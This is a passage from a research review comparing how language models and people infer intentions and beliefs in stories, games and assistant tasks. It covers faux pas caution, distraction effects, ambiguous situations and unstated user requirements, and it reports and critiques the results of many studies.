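Extra history also had mixed effects in an older experiment with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In *INTERINTENT*, Liu, Anand and colleagues (2024) had models play Avalon, a game in which three loyal players try to complete quests and two disloyal players try to sabotage them without being identified. Before speaking, each player picked two or three intentions from a list, such as casting doubt on a player who had been on a failed quest. Models and three master's students tried to identify those intentions.

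The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines the share of chosen intentions that were right with the share of right intentions that were chosen. When players' private thoughts were available, GPT-4 scored 83.8 on its own games and people scored 83.3. With only the public speeches, GPT-4 scored 46.9 and people scored 65.2. Both did worse without the thoughts, which often state the intention outright, but GPT-4's score fell about twice as much.

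We would expect that pattern if models needed explicit detail more than people do, but it comes from three students and a model that is long out of date. In the easier task, GPT-4 was summarising intentions it had chosen itself. The players that people had to read were also language models, and people may find other people easier to read.

Liu and colleagues then tested whether guesses improved later in the game, when more had happened. They generally did in games that GPT-3.5 had played. For the longer speeches in GPT-4's games, scores went up and down, and GPT-3.5's guesses became noticeably worse. People scored about the same throughout. Liu and colleagues suggest that people could tell the intention from what a player had just said and didn't need the earlier rounds. Steady accuracy can therefore mean that a reader is ignoring useful evidence, as GPT-4o seemed to in the planning puzzles,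 or already has enough.

### More text and more evidence

Suppose a guest in a story complains of the heat. Adding that she is wearing brown shoes makes the story longer without helping the host judge what she wants. Adding that the window beside her is closed helps much more. A few thousand extra words of a novel, or a record of everything a user has asked an assistant, may contain many details like the shoes and only one like the window.

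In *Do Large Language Models Possess a Theory of Mind?*, Bujka, Lukács and colleagues (2025) gave thirty university students and five models the Strange Stories, a psychological test in which readers explain why someone in a short scene acted as they did. The scenes involve such things as lies, jokes and misunderstandings. The researchers also included stories about animals and physical events. They removed helpful clues from one version of each story and added distracting information to another.

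Removing clues significantly lowered the scores of Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 and Phi 3, but not those of GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 or people. Adding distractions had no significant effect on the models or the people. This is some of the most direct evidence that certain models need more relevant detail than people, and that not all models do. But the published analysis combines all the types of story, so it doesn't show how much of the drop came from judging people. The human participants were students reading in a second language, which may have lowered the human baseline.

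Newer models make few mistakes on the original stories. De Haan and colleagues found that recent reasoning models made no mistakes on lies, jokes, white lies and misunderstandings, and only a few on sarcasm and double bluff. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), all 120 of GPT-5's answers about eight stories were correct, compared with 295 of 400 in an earlier set of human answers about the same stories. Neither study removed any clues, so they don't show how much of each story the models needed.

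Distractions did little harm in these short stories but have done more in other tests. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) recounts earlier work showing that irrelevant facts lower models' accuracy on school arithmetic and that models often use information less well when it is in certain parts of a long text. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of unhelpful material to eleven tests, including document search, mathematics and questions about people. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 with nothing added, 70.8 with a random document, 62.5 with an unrelated conversation and 48.0 with material written to resemble the question without helping to answer it.

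Lee and colleagues used a type of average that gives extra weight to low scores, but an ordinary average of the same results still falls sharply, from 80 to 57. Most of the drop clearly came from added material that resembled the question. On BBQ, which tests whether a model falls back on stereotypes about people, Gemini scored 94.0 with nothing added, 90.0 with a random document and 60.5 with material resembling the question. The paper's discussion attributes the fall to 60.5 to random material, but its own results don't support this. For judging intentions, the worrying additions are therefore details that seem relevant to what somebody wants but aren't.

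Reasoning for longer doesn't reliably protect a model from distractions. Lee and colleagues found that when distractions were present, accuracy fell as models reasoned more. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) similarly reports that, with pictures, models given extra training in reasoning mentioned irrelevant objects more often than the models they were built from, and more often treated those objects as evidence when they got the answer wrong.

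By contrast, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) found in *The Illusion of Robustness* that more reasoning partly helped. Their distractions were mostly strings of invented words, which can't suggest a wrong answer as a plausible but irrelevant fact can. They put 10,000 tokens of this nonsense before questions on science, general knowledge and other subjects. The newest models' average accuracy hardly changed, moving by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 for GPT-5.4 on any of four tests.

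The averages conceal changes in both directions. Let Δᵢ be the change in a model's accuracy on question i when the nonsense is added. Zhang and colleagues compare two averages over all N questions:

average change = (1/N) Σ Δᵢ

instability = (1/N) Σ |Δᵢ|

If a model's accuracy rises from 50% to 80% on one question and falls from 80% to 50% on another, the average change is zero even though accuracy changed by 30 points on each. On one multiple-choice test, accuracy fell by 26 points for GPT-5.4 and 10 points for GPT-5.5 on the tenth of questions where each model's accuracy dropped most, after allowing for random variation in answers. The affected questions differed between models, and questions that seemed ambiguous were no more likely to be affected. But answers a model had been unsure of tended to change more.

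None of these questions was about intentions, and Zhang and colleagues tested no people. But their result matters for any experiment that adds a detail to a story to see whether the model then understands it, because any addition might have changed the model's answer to a single story. Wu and Shi checked for this in their story about the insurance employee. They added a sentence about an armchair, equal in length to the one about the grudge, and found that it had little effect.

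## When to commit to the likeliest explanation

Jill has just moved house and put up new curtains. Her best friend Lisa comes round, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will get some new ones. Most people who read this story conclude that Lisa didn't know the curtains were new. The story doesn't say so, but people rarely insult something a friend has just bought, and Lisa would be unlikely to hope for new curtains unless she thought these were old.

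When given stories like this in April 2023, GPT-4 often answered that it was unclear what the speaker knew. An examiner would mark that answer wrong and might conclude that GPT-4 needed more context than people do. Strachan and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 had failed to make the inference, or had made it but not committed to it.

The curtains story comes from the faux pas test, one of five tests in their study of 1,907 people. About 50 people took each test. Another 757 read the altered false-belief stories described earlier, and 900 took part in a follow-up faux pas experiment. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B, an open model from Meta, took each test 15 times, in a new chat each time. The table compares their results with people's.

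| Test | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | LLaMA2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Equal | Equal | Equal |
| Irony | Better | Worse | Worse |
| Hints | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Strange Stories | Better | No clear difference | Worse |
| Faux pas | Worse | Worse | Better |

GPT-4 did worse than people only on the faux pas stories, where GPT-3.5 scored close to zero. LLaMA2, otherwise the weakest of the three models, got every one of them right in all but one run.

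Both GPT models recognised that remarks like Lisa's would hurt the listener. They went wrong on what the speaker knew, mostly by answering that the story didn't give enough information. Only 2 of 349 responses said that the speaker did know. The 349 are presumably the wrong answers among the 450 that the two models gave.

### Three explanations for GPT-4's answer

Strachan and colleagues considered three explanations. GPT-4 may have been unable to work out what Lisa knew, because the story never mentions the norm that people don't insult a friend's new purchase. It may have considered both that she knew and that she didn't, without judging either more likely. Or it may have judged that she probably didn't know but declined to say so because it required too much certainty before committing to an answer.

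The difference matters for the claim that models need more contextual detail. A more explicit story would supply what GPT-4 lacked if it couldn't make the inference, but if it was only cautious, it had already reached the right conclusion and the added detail would just lead it to state it.

To find out, the researchers kept the same stories but asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or that she didn't know. A model that can't make the inference should still fail, and one that can't rank the possibilities should call them equally plausible. A cautious model should answer correctly, because it only has to pick the likelier possibility.

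GPT-4 answered every one of these questions correctly. GPT-3.5 also improved greatly, although it needed a follow-up question for about 3% of the stories and failed to recognise the faux pas in about 9%. GPT-4's result is strong evidence that it could tell which explanation was more likely, provided it was using the story to decide.

### One story with three endings

The model might not have been using the story. In the original test, the speaker never knows the relevant fact, so a model that always answers that the speaker didn't know gets full marks. Strachan and colleagues therefore wrote six new stories, each with three possible endings. In one story, Michael was an awkward boy who spent his time at school alone, writing poetry. He has since become much more confident, and at a reunion he meets Amanda, who was in his English class.

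The question was again whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know. Each of the 900 people answered it for one version of one story, and each model answered it 15 times for every version. The table shows the rate of unsure answers from people and GPT-4 across all six stories, with Amanda's remarks as examples.

| What Amanda says to Michael | What it suggests | People unsure | GPT-4 unsure |
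|---|---|---|---|
| She hopes an awkward boy who wrote poetry isn't there tonight | She hasn't recognised him | 11 of 303 (4%) | 6 of 90 (7%) |
| Does he know where the bar is? | Nothing either way | 28 of 303 (9%) | 42 of 90 (47%) |
| Does he still write poetry? | She remembers him | 0 of 298 (0%) | 17 of 90 (19%) |

Both people and GPT-4 said "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance, and "knew" more often when it suggested knowledge, than when it suggested neither. GPT-4 was therefore using the story. A reviewer's informal test, described in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*, supports this. The reviewer gave GPT-4 no story and asked it to answer yes or no to whether Joe more likely knew that Mike was in the cubicles. GPT-4 nearly always said yes, so it did not assume ignorance by default.

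LLaMA2 did seem to have a habit of answering that the speaker didn't know. It said "didn't know" more often after a faux pas than after a neutral remark, so the story had some influence. But its answers showed no reliable difference between neutral remarks and those suggesting that the speaker knew. It also reported an offensive remark in every version of every story, even when the speaker only asked for the bar. GPT-3.5 reported one in 71% of the neutral versions, compared with 15% for GPT-4 and 19% for people. The original test contains no harmless remarks and no speakers who know, so LLaMA2 never lost a mark for its habit and appeared to understand faux pas better than people do.

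GPT-4's doubts in this experiment are harder to judge. A question about the bar doesn't show whether Amanda remembers Michael, yet over 90% of people still chose one explanation. In this case, GPT-4's reluctance to choose seems at least as reasonable as people's confidence. But when a woman asks Michael whether he still writes poetry, she obviously knows that he used to. No one who read a version of this kind was unsure, while GPT-4 was unsure in almost a fifth of these cases.

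A high commitment threshold doesn't fully explain those 17 answers, because a reader doesn't need to be confident to say which explanation is likelier. GPT-4 may have given the remark less weight than people did, or its caution may have extended even to questions that ask only which explanation is likelier. The 90 answers came from six stories, so one or two puzzling stories could account for most of the 17. Still, excess caution explains the original faux pas results better than it explains these answers.

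### Whether "unclear" is a wrong answer

One reviewer of the study shared GPT-4's doubts about a different story, in which readers must judge whether Uncle Tom knew that a pie was an apple pie. The reviewer suggested that Tom might have known and assumed that the bakers knew he disliked apple. Something similar had happened with a banana cake to someone close to the reviewer. When Strachan and colleagues checked, only 78% of people had given the expected answer about Tom, the second-lowest score for any story. They replaced the example in their paper with the curtains story, on which 92% of people agreed.

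So "unclear" is easier to defend for the pie story than for the curtains story, even though the answer key treats them alike. About one person in five didn't give the expected answer about Tom, and it's reasonable for a model to hesitate there too.

The faux pas test gives both wrong and unclear answers a score of zero, so the best strategy is always to give the likelier answer, however doubtful it is. A model can't tell this from the question. Outside the test, a wrong answer usually does more harm than admitting doubt. If Jill asks an assistant whether Lisa meant to hurt her, a confident mistake could damage their friendship.

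A reader can give a best guess and still acknowledge the missing information, as in "Probably not, though the story doesn't say." Strachan and colleagues tried a more lenient scoring that gave credit for mentioning the right explanation as a possibility. Holl-Etten, Schnaderbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models*, point out that this barely raised the GPT models' scores. The models had usually answered that information was missing, without offering a guess. This is a shortcoming in GPT-4's case because it could name the likelier explanation when asked.

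People also gave answers that didn't match the answer key. The test first asks whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, and some people said no because the speaker had forgotten. They understood the speaker's state of mind but wouldn't assign blame. The researchers therefore based the main scores only on the question about what the speaker knew.

### How the wording of a question affects caution

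Another reviewer objected that a model too cautious to go beyond the text should fail every test of implied meaning, including the hinting task, on which GPT-4 beat people. Strachan and colleagues answer that in the hinting task a model can describe what a speaker might mean, whereas the faux pas question requires it to state as fact something the story doesn't confirm. If they are right, the same model should be cautious on some questions about a story and decisive on others.

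Earlier results support this. *ToMChallenges* (Ma, Gao and Xu, 2023) tested language models on 60 false-belief stories, using six question formats, such as multiple choice, filling in a blank and open questions. In one story, Neila moves a towel while Juanita is out of the attic. When asked where Juanita will look for it, a model sometimes replied that the text doesn't provide this information. The paper called such answers "overly conservative". The table shows the types of error in the two formats that allowed longer answers, out of 720 answers per model.

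| Model | Credited someone with knowledge they lacked | Said there wasn't enough information | Added or contradicted details |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-003 | 194 | 6 | 5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66 | 117 | 52 |
| GPT-4 | 33 | 45 | 11 |

The oldest of the three models, text-davinci-003, almost always committed to an answer and was often wrong. About half of the two newer models' errors came from declining to infer anything. Text-davinci-003 and GPT-3.5 Turbo made similar numbers of errors, so an overall score would not show this difference.

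GPT-3.5 Turbo's caution depended heavily on the question format. Half of the stories concern a bag with a misleading label, and most of the model's overly conservative answers were about these. On these same stories, it scored 96% when it had to fill in a blank and 37% when it answered an open question. It also scored only 46% when judging statements true or false, so removing the chance to abstain didn't always lead to a high score. Ma and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show how often a person would say that the text doesn't give the answer.

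*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Sarıtaş, Tezören and Durmazkeser, 2025) lists "conservative errors" among the known failures of models on theory-of-mind tests, and credits the idea to Ma and colleagues. Of the 49 papers in the review that ran experiments on language models, only 17 compared the models with people.

In *Boosting Theory-of-Mind Performance in Large Language Models via Prompting*, Rahimi Moghaddam and Honey (2023) made that comparison with 16 short stories. In one, Sarah leaves her shoes under her dress and goes shopping. Her sister borrows the shoes and later puts them under the bed. The question is whether Sarah, getting ready for a dance, assumes the shoes are under her dress. GPT-3.5 Turbo did worse than an older model, mainly because it often replied that it couldn't tell.

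The researchers then put two worked examples before each story and told the models to think step by step. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy rose from about 50% to 91% and GPT-4's from about 79% to 100%, compared with 87% for people. The examples contained no information about Sarah, so a lack of information in her story can't have caused the original failures. Examples that weren't about people's beliefs also helped GPT-4 and an older model with stories they had previously got wrong. Each of the two main examples ended with a definite answer, which may have taught the models to commit to an answer as well as to reason.

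The human score of 87% also needs careful interpretation, because people had 18 seconds to read each story and could then only click "yes" or "no". They couldn't say that the story was unclear, while the models could write whatever they liked. The marking was also lenient in one respect, since an answer that called the matter unclear counted as correct if it explained that everything depended on whether the sister had told Sarah. Without that explanation, it counted as wrong.

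When Holl-Etten and colleagues tested GPT-4 on faux pas in November 2023, it scored 92%, close to the 95% scored by 59 people in an earlier study and well above GPT-4's score of about 60% in Strachan and colleagues' experiment. But Holl-Etten and colleagues told GPT-4 to give the single most likely answer, and they didn't mark it down for words such as "maybe". They also scored six questions about each faux pas, only one of which was about what the speaker knew or remembered. A model could get that one wrong in every story and still score 83%. GPT-4 may have improved between April and November, but these differences alone could explain the higher score.

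With the instruction, GPT-4 usually gave its best guess, but it still hedged. It used words such as "maybe" in about 36% of its English answers and 42% of its German ones. On a similar test for which Holl-Etten and colleagues had people's answers, GPT-4 hedged in nearly 30% of its answers, while people hedged in about 6%.

All these tests of caution used models from 2023. Newer tests often can't detect caution, since some, including *DRInQ*, don't let models decline to answer. In the 2026 rerun of FANToM, GPT-5.5 failed to credit a participant with an unconfirmed belief. This suggests that some caution persists, but one case can't show how often newer models are too cautious.

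### Inferences that people accept and models reject

Two studies from April 2026 reach almost opposite conclusions about slightly newer models. In *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information*, De Santis, Bonetti and colleagues (2026) found that models rejected reasonable inferences. They gave Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o mini 30 short texts, half about social situations and half mainly factual. Each model broke the text into simple statements, some stated outright and others implied, such as what a person intended or felt. It then challenged its own inferences and discarded any it considered unsupported.

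People sorted the same statements into facts, reasonable deductions and errors. For the social texts, Mistral classed 22.5% of the statements as wrong, while people classed 7% as wrong. GPT-4o mini was also reliably stricter than people, who classed 1.5% of its statements as wrong. For the factual texts, neither model differed reliably from people.

De Santis and colleagues suggest that the difference disappeared mainly because people became stricter when the text gave them less information. That fits GPT-4o mini, since people rejected 14.9% of its statements about the factual texts. It fits Mistral less well, because people's rejections of Mistral's statements rose by about 4 points, to 10.9%, while Mistral's own rejections fell by nearly 8 points, to 14.8%. The human judges also differed, with university students reading the social texts and paid online workers reading the factual ones.

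The models were strict partly because of their instructions. The prompts told them to look for unsupported inferences and gave examples of ones to discard, so different examples could have made them more lenient. The people were not prompted to find fault in this way. The people also judged inferences that a model had already written, which is easier than thinking of them.

Caution wasn't the main reason the models' lists were incomplete either. People suggested many missing statements about the social texts, but only 10% of their additions for Mistral and 12.5% for GPT-4o mini matched something the model had discarded. The models had never generated the rest, so lowering the commitment threshold would recover few of these inferences.

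The models were also less willing to say in what order two events happened. They found no clear order between events in the social texts about a third of the time, compared with 7% for people. On the factual texts, the models did so about as often, while the majority of people never did. Some of these cases may reflect inconsistency, because the researchers asked each model about every pair of events twice, in both orders, and treated the events as unrelated if the two answers conflicted.

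### Ambiguous relationships

In the other study, models were too quick to settle on an interpretation. For *What Did They Mean?* (2026), Yuan, Han and colleagues wrote 24 questions about romance, teachers, workplaces and friendships, none with enough evidence for a firm answer. In one, a woman laughs at everything her date says all evening, then says goodbye without mentioning another meeting. In March 2025 the researchers put each question to GPT-4o, Claude Opus and Gemini Flash. Only 9 of the 72 responses left the interpretation open.

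Gemini relied heavily on the laughter to conclude that there was "a strong possibility" that the woman wanted to meet again. Claude told a student who felt underrated by a teacher that they were "probably reading too much into it", and offered another explanation. These answers resemble the overly strong readings of "confidently" and "sheepish" in *DRInQ*, except that here no answer was correct.

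The figure of 9 in 72 depends on a strict definition. To count as keeping the uncertainty open, a response had to acknowledge it, avoid settling on one interpretation and give no advice that assumed one. Only 29 responses (40%) gave a single account of what had happened. Most of the others fell short because they gave advice or hedged while favouring one interpretation.

When asked about a friend who hadn't repaid a debt, Gemini leaned towards one explanation and recommended a direct but gentle conversation. Yuan and colleagues counted this as settling the matter too early. But the advice seems sensible, because asking the friend is a good way to find out whether they forgot the debt or avoided it, and most people would probably suggest it. The researchers collected no answers from people, so nobody knows how many people would have met the same standard.

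The first author classified all the responses, but the published counts conflict. Sixty-three responses gave unwarranted advice, and 63 favoured one interpretation while hedging. The 9 that kept the uncertainty open should have done neither, so the same 63 must have done both. The two counts should therefore match for Claude, but the paper reports that 16 of its 24 responses gave such advice and 22 hedged in this way. Those two figures can't both be right, which makes the total of 9 doubtful too. The examples still show that the models often favoured one explanation when the evidence didn't.

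### How models can seem both cautious and hasty

The findings conflict partly because the studies differ in what they count as a good answer. "Lisa probably didn't know" is a good reply to the curtains story, and Strachan and colleagues wanted GPT-4 to say something like it. "She's probably interested" has the same form, but Yuan and colleagues would count it as a failure. The stories differ in how strongly the evidence favours one explanation. Lisa's remark makes little sense if she knew about the curtains, while a woman may laugh all evening out of politeness. A good reader should therefore commit to an explanation of Lisa's remark but hold back on the woman's laughter. A model that does the opposite is too cautious about the first and too hasty about the second.

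The questions also call for different kinds of answer. "Did Lisa know?" sounds like a question about the text, so "the story doesn't say" is a natural reply. Yuan and colleagues told the models to act as a thoughtful assistant helping someone interpret an ambiguous situation, which invites an interpretation. De Santis and colleagues told them to look for unsupported inferences. Each instruction encourages the behaviour that the researchers then observed.

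Model generation probably matters too, but it can't explain all the differences between models. Ma and colleagues found that text-davinci-003 hardly ever declined to make an inference, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 often did. Strachan and colleagues suspect that post-training to avoid false statements made the GPT models cautious, and later training may have changed how readily they commit. Yet GPT-4o mini was strict in one of the April studies, while GPT-4o was quick to interpret in the other. The two models differ in size but belong to the same generation, so the different tasks are a more likely cause than model generation.

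Whether a question is written in the first or third person seems to affect which conclusion a model reaches more than whether it reaches one. Yuan and colleagues wrote half of their questions in the first person and half about someone else. Models built on the narrator's interpretation in 13 of 36 first-person responses and 7 of 36 third-person ones, and replaced it with a different interpretation in 3 and 6, respectively. With so few responses, these differences could be due to chance. The models gave unwarranted advice about equally often, in 32 first-person and 31 third-person responses. The faux pas stories are also about other people, but that alone probably doesn't explain GPT-4's caution, because models rarely held back in Yuan and colleagues' third-person questions.

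For a clearer test, researchers could give the same model several versions of the curtains story. They could ask whether Lisa knew, ask which explanation is likelier, and have Jill describe the visit herself before asking what Lisa meant. People would answer the same questions and, like the model, could say they aren't sure. Other versions would add evidence, such as a line where Lisa asks whether the curtains came with the house. If a model names the likelier explanation from the start but answers the direct question only after that line, it could already infer what Lisa knew but needed the extra detail to commit to that conclusion.

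## Assistants that work from incomplete requests

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) gives an example of a request that leaves out something the user takes for granted. A manager tells an assistant to forward a project's email thread to a new vendor. The thread contains internal comments about pricing strategy, and she assumes that nobody would send those.

A human colleague might have been in the meeting about prices, might remember what the team sent the last vendor, and would recognise the manager. An AI assistant often has none of these advantages. It receives only what its software passes to it, may have no record of earlier conversations, and usually can't check who is typing.

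The assistant could act on the literal words and forward everything, guess that the manager wants the comments removed, or ask her. To use illustrative numbers, suppose it puts the probability that she wants them removed at 0.9. Answering a question costs her 2 minutes. If the assistant removes comments she wanted to include, she spends 10 minutes putting that right. If it reveals comments she wanted to keep private, the harm is equivalent to losing 500 minutes of work. The average costs are then:

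- Forward everything: 0.9 × 500 = 450 minutes
- Remove the comments: 0.1 × 10 = 1 minute
- Ask first: 2 minutes

Guessing is the best choice here because a wrong guess is easy to fix. But suppose there are two threads she could mean, the assistant is still 90% sure which one, and sending the wrong one would reveal private comments, a harm equivalent to losing 500 minutes. Guessing would then lose 0.1 × 500 = 50 minutes on average, so the assistant should ask. The commitment threshold should be higher when a mistake would do more harm.

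Asking has limits too. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that organises someone's week. It can probably move a routine appointment without permission, but it shouldn't cancel an important meeting without asking. If it keeps asking for confirmation, it becomes much less useful. Asking also achieves little when the person lacks the time or knowledge to answer.

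An assistant can sometimes avoid guessing or asking by looking for the missing detail itself. For example, an assistant asked to forward a thread could read it first.

### Requirements that users leave unsaid

Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, of the data company Labelbox, tested how well 16 models acted as assistants on a simulated iPhone. They wrote 205 scenarios with the help of language models and sorted the scenarios' unstated requirements into four categories. The last column shows how often GPT-5.2-pro, the best model, met every requirement in a scenario.

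| Category | Scenarios | Example request | What the user leaves unsaid | GPT-5.2-pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit reasoning | 70 | Turn on Do Not Disturb (during a medical appointment) | Emergency contacts may still need to get through | 51.4% |
| Catastrophic risk | 56 | Delete old documents to free up space | Keep active projects and files without a backup | 48.2% |
| Privacy and security | 46 | Forward the thread to the new vendor | Remove the internal comments | 47.8% |
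| Accessibility | 33 | Set up video calls with my grandmother (from a user with impaired vision) | Use larger text, high contrast and voice guidance | 42.4% |

Overall, GPT-5.2-pro succeeded in 48.3% of scenarios, GPT-5 in 44.9% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 39.5%. Most scenarios had three to five requirements, and missing any one counted as failure. On average, GPT-5.2-pro met 73% of a scenario's requirements.

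No people attempted the tasks, so the 48.3% isn't evidence that models need more detail than people. Two experts checked that each requirement was reasonable and that an assistant could discover it. But people may agree with a requirement when they read it and still not think of it themselves while setting up someone's phone.

The way the researchers chose scenarios also lowered the scores. An automated process made each scenario harder until a model failed it, and the researchers kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. The results therefore don't show how often assistants mishandle ordinary requests. The models also couldn't ask the user questions.

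Many of the failures happened even though the missing information was available. In one scenario, a user wants captions during a lecture. Most models turned on captions on the iPhone, but the lecture was playing through an Apple TV, which has its own caption settings. Gemini 3 Flash checked where the lecture was playing and turned on captions there. Models skipped this check in 73% of such scenarios. When archiving old documents, 68% of models didn't check whether any were still awaiting legal review.

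In other scenarios, models found the right setting but missed another that it depended on. One user wants to share a pair of earbuds with a colleague so that both can hear a podcast. For both to hear everything at a similar volume, the assistant has to combine the left and right channels and centre the volume balance, which is set far to one side. The models combined the channels 89% of the time but also centred the balance only 11% of the time.

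People might miss some of these requirements too. In one scenario, the assistant has to know that live captions don't support Swahili and choose British English for a user in Kenya. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that such knowledge may be hard to discover. Letting models reason for longer raised scores by 1.5 points at most.

Experiments in *AURA* (2026) help separate the benefit of looking things up from the benefit of inferring what the user needs. Someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether the colleague is free. Replies that only answered the literal question scored 0.22 out of 1 for covering such unstated needs. A system that could look things up but had no separate step for inferring intentions scored 0.73, and adding that step raised the score to 0.80. The step helped most with questions about whether someone was available, where it added 0.29. GPT-4o mini judged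 the replies, so small differences in these scores deserve some caution.

### A partner whose goal is partly known

*Theory of Mind in Action* (Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh, 2025) included human participants. The study uses a game in which a player on a grid wants a gem behind locked doors, and a helper fetches keys or opens doors. In one scenario, the player walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem is behind both that door and a yellow one, so a good helper brings both keys.

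Fifty-two students each played the helper in 10 of the 20 scenarios after receiving the rules and two worked problems. The models received nearly the same material, except that they read the grid as text while the students watched animations. In a second condition, the models received seven worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and some extra rules. The table shows how often the students and models correctly identified what the player wanted.

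| | Nearly the same information as people | More worked examples and rules |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50% | 85% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 60% | 80% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 5% | 30% |
| People | 80% | not tested |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 matched people only with the additional help. The extra rules required them to infer which gem the player wanted from their movements and words, and to check their answers against the grid. The help added no facts about the scenario being tested, so it must have improved how the models used the information they had. Without it, the models often treated "Can you unlock this red door?" as the whole task and overlooked a blue door that also blocked the way to the gem.

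These figures are less precise than they look, because each scenario is worth 5 points. DeepSeek R1's 20-point deficit to people in the first condition wasn't statistically reliable, although GPT-4o's 30-point deficit was. Some of the gap may come from reading a map as text. Saad and colleagues also limited the models to 512 tokens of output, which may have held back a model that reasons at length.

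The models also had to classify each instruction as clear or unclear. Twelve of the 20 were incomplete or ambiguous, and the reported scores imply that GPT-4o labelled all 20 unclear in the first condition. With the additional help, it still labelled five of the eight clear instructions unclear. An assistant that labels every request unclear can't use that label to decide when to ask a question.

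DeepSeek R1 identified the player's goal in 60% to 80% of the game scenarios but met all the requirements in only 22% of the iPhone scenarios. One likely reason is that the game supplies much more shared context. The helper knows the rules, sees the whole map and watches the player move, so it has to infer only which gem the player wants. The phone assistant receives a request and a description of some apps and settings, and it has to think of the unstated requirements and look up the relevant facts. The scoring also differs, since identifying one goal is easier than meeting several requirements at once. People were tested only on the game, so it is unknown whether their scores would drop as much on the iPhone scenarios.

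### Asking about hidden goals

A user who asks a banking chatbot to pay the rent may expect it to use a credit card at the end of the month. If the chatbot pays immediately from the current account, the user may face overdraft charges. Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) use this example in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* to explain why an assistant might need to ask about goals the user hasn't mentioned.

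In November 2026 they reported tests of whether asking questions helps, using planning puzzles rather than bank customers. In each puzzle, a model saw some of the user's goals, the plan the user expected it to follow, and where the user's beliefs about the situation were wrong. It had to list all the user's goals. In the first experiment, it answered directly. In the second, the researchers told it to ask questions first, and a DeepSeek model that knew the goals answered in place of a user. The table shows the percentage of puzzles in which the model listed every goal and no others, for runs with the same wording of the final question.

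| Puzzle | Gemma 4 26B, direct | Gemma 4 26B, after asking | Qwen3.5 27B, direct | Qwen3.5 27B, after asking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 13 | 42 | 19 | 27 |
| Making snacks | 20 | 18 | 24 | 13 |
| Driving deliveries | 31 | 32 | 39 | 31 |
| Operating rovers | 22 | 21 | 52 | 37 |
| Operating satellites | 4 | 8 | 12 | 11 |

Across the five types of puzzle, Gemma's average rose from 18% to 24%, almost entirely because of the block puzzles, while Qwen's fell from 29% to 24%. Asking had a better result when the final question was worded differently, with Gemma's average rising from 12% to 27% and Qwen's staying at about 23%. Asking more questions didn't clearly help, since Gemma asked about two per puzzle and Qwen about four.

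After asking questions, both models more often listed goals the user didn't have, which was part of the problem. With the first wording, the share of answers containing such goals rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen. The DeepSeek model's answers also varied in quality. Sometimes it listed every goal, which left little to infer, and sometimes it included false information. A real user might answer more reliably, or might be unable to explain what they want. The experiment therefore shows that a model can ask questions without benefiting from the answers, but not how much a person's answers would help.

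Sikes and Sreedharan also found that no model asked a question unprompted in the first experiment. But the prompt told the models to name the user's goals, and they had only one turn to do so. The result therefore can't distinguish a tendency not to ask questions from following the prompt.

### Using a record of earlier dealings

Earlier conversations can supply detail without interrupting the user. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *IntPro*, trained small models to infer an intention from the current situation and to consult the person's history only when it seemed likely to help. They tested this on three kinds of behaviour:

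- Readers highlighted words in articles, and the model inferred what they wanted to know, such as a definition or a comparison.
- Characters spoke in scripted dialogue, and the model inferred what each remark was meant to do.
- People posted on the Chinese social network Weibo, and the model inferred why.

When a model consults the history, it writes one or more possible explanations of the behaviour, then searches for past records with similar explanations. This is meant to find occasions when the person had the same purpose, rather than ones that only involved the same topic. The table gives the accuracy of one trained model, based on Qwen3-4B, with and without the freedom to choose.

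| | Never uses history | Always uses history | Chooses when to use it | How often it chose history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highlights | 48.7% | 45.4% | 51.5% | 12% |
| Dialogue | 67.3% | 66.9% | 69.7% | 20% |
| Weibo posts | 75.5% | 77.2% | 79.6% | 45% |

Always adding history lowered accuracy on highlights by 3 points and raised it on Weibo posts by less than 2. Letting the model choose when to use history raised accuracy by 2 to 4 points over never using it. Using history just as often but at random was 2 to 3 points less accurate than letting the model choose, so the model had some ability to tell when history would help. Always choosing the better of the two answers, with or without history, would have added another 6 to 7 points.

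A speaker's history works like a prior based on that person's habits. "You are really good" can be sincere or sarcastic, and records of the speaker's earlier praise led the model to the right answer. But the same approach misled it about "Just do nothing", which was meant as advice. The records it retrieved were mostly denials, so it interpreted the remark as opposition.

Gemini 3 Flash, which had no special training for the task, gained more from being given history. In two sets of runs, its accuracy rose by 2 to 8 points on highlights, 5 to 6 on dialogue and 17 to 21 on Weibo posts. It had more room to improve because its starting accuracy was lower than the trained model's, especially on the posts. Liu, Wu and colleagues didn't test people with or without the same records, so their results don't show whether a person would need the history less.

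The records in this study included the correct intention behind each past action. An everyday assistant works from whatever its memory software saved, and that software can lose implicit detail. Suppose an assistant suggests sending meeting notes every Friday. The user may say yes, carry on as if they had agreed, or ignore the suggestion. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) compares how three memory systems handle these responses. On average, the systems recorded a general preference in 75% of cases after explicit agreement, 35% after implicit agreement and 30% when the user didn't take up the suggestion.

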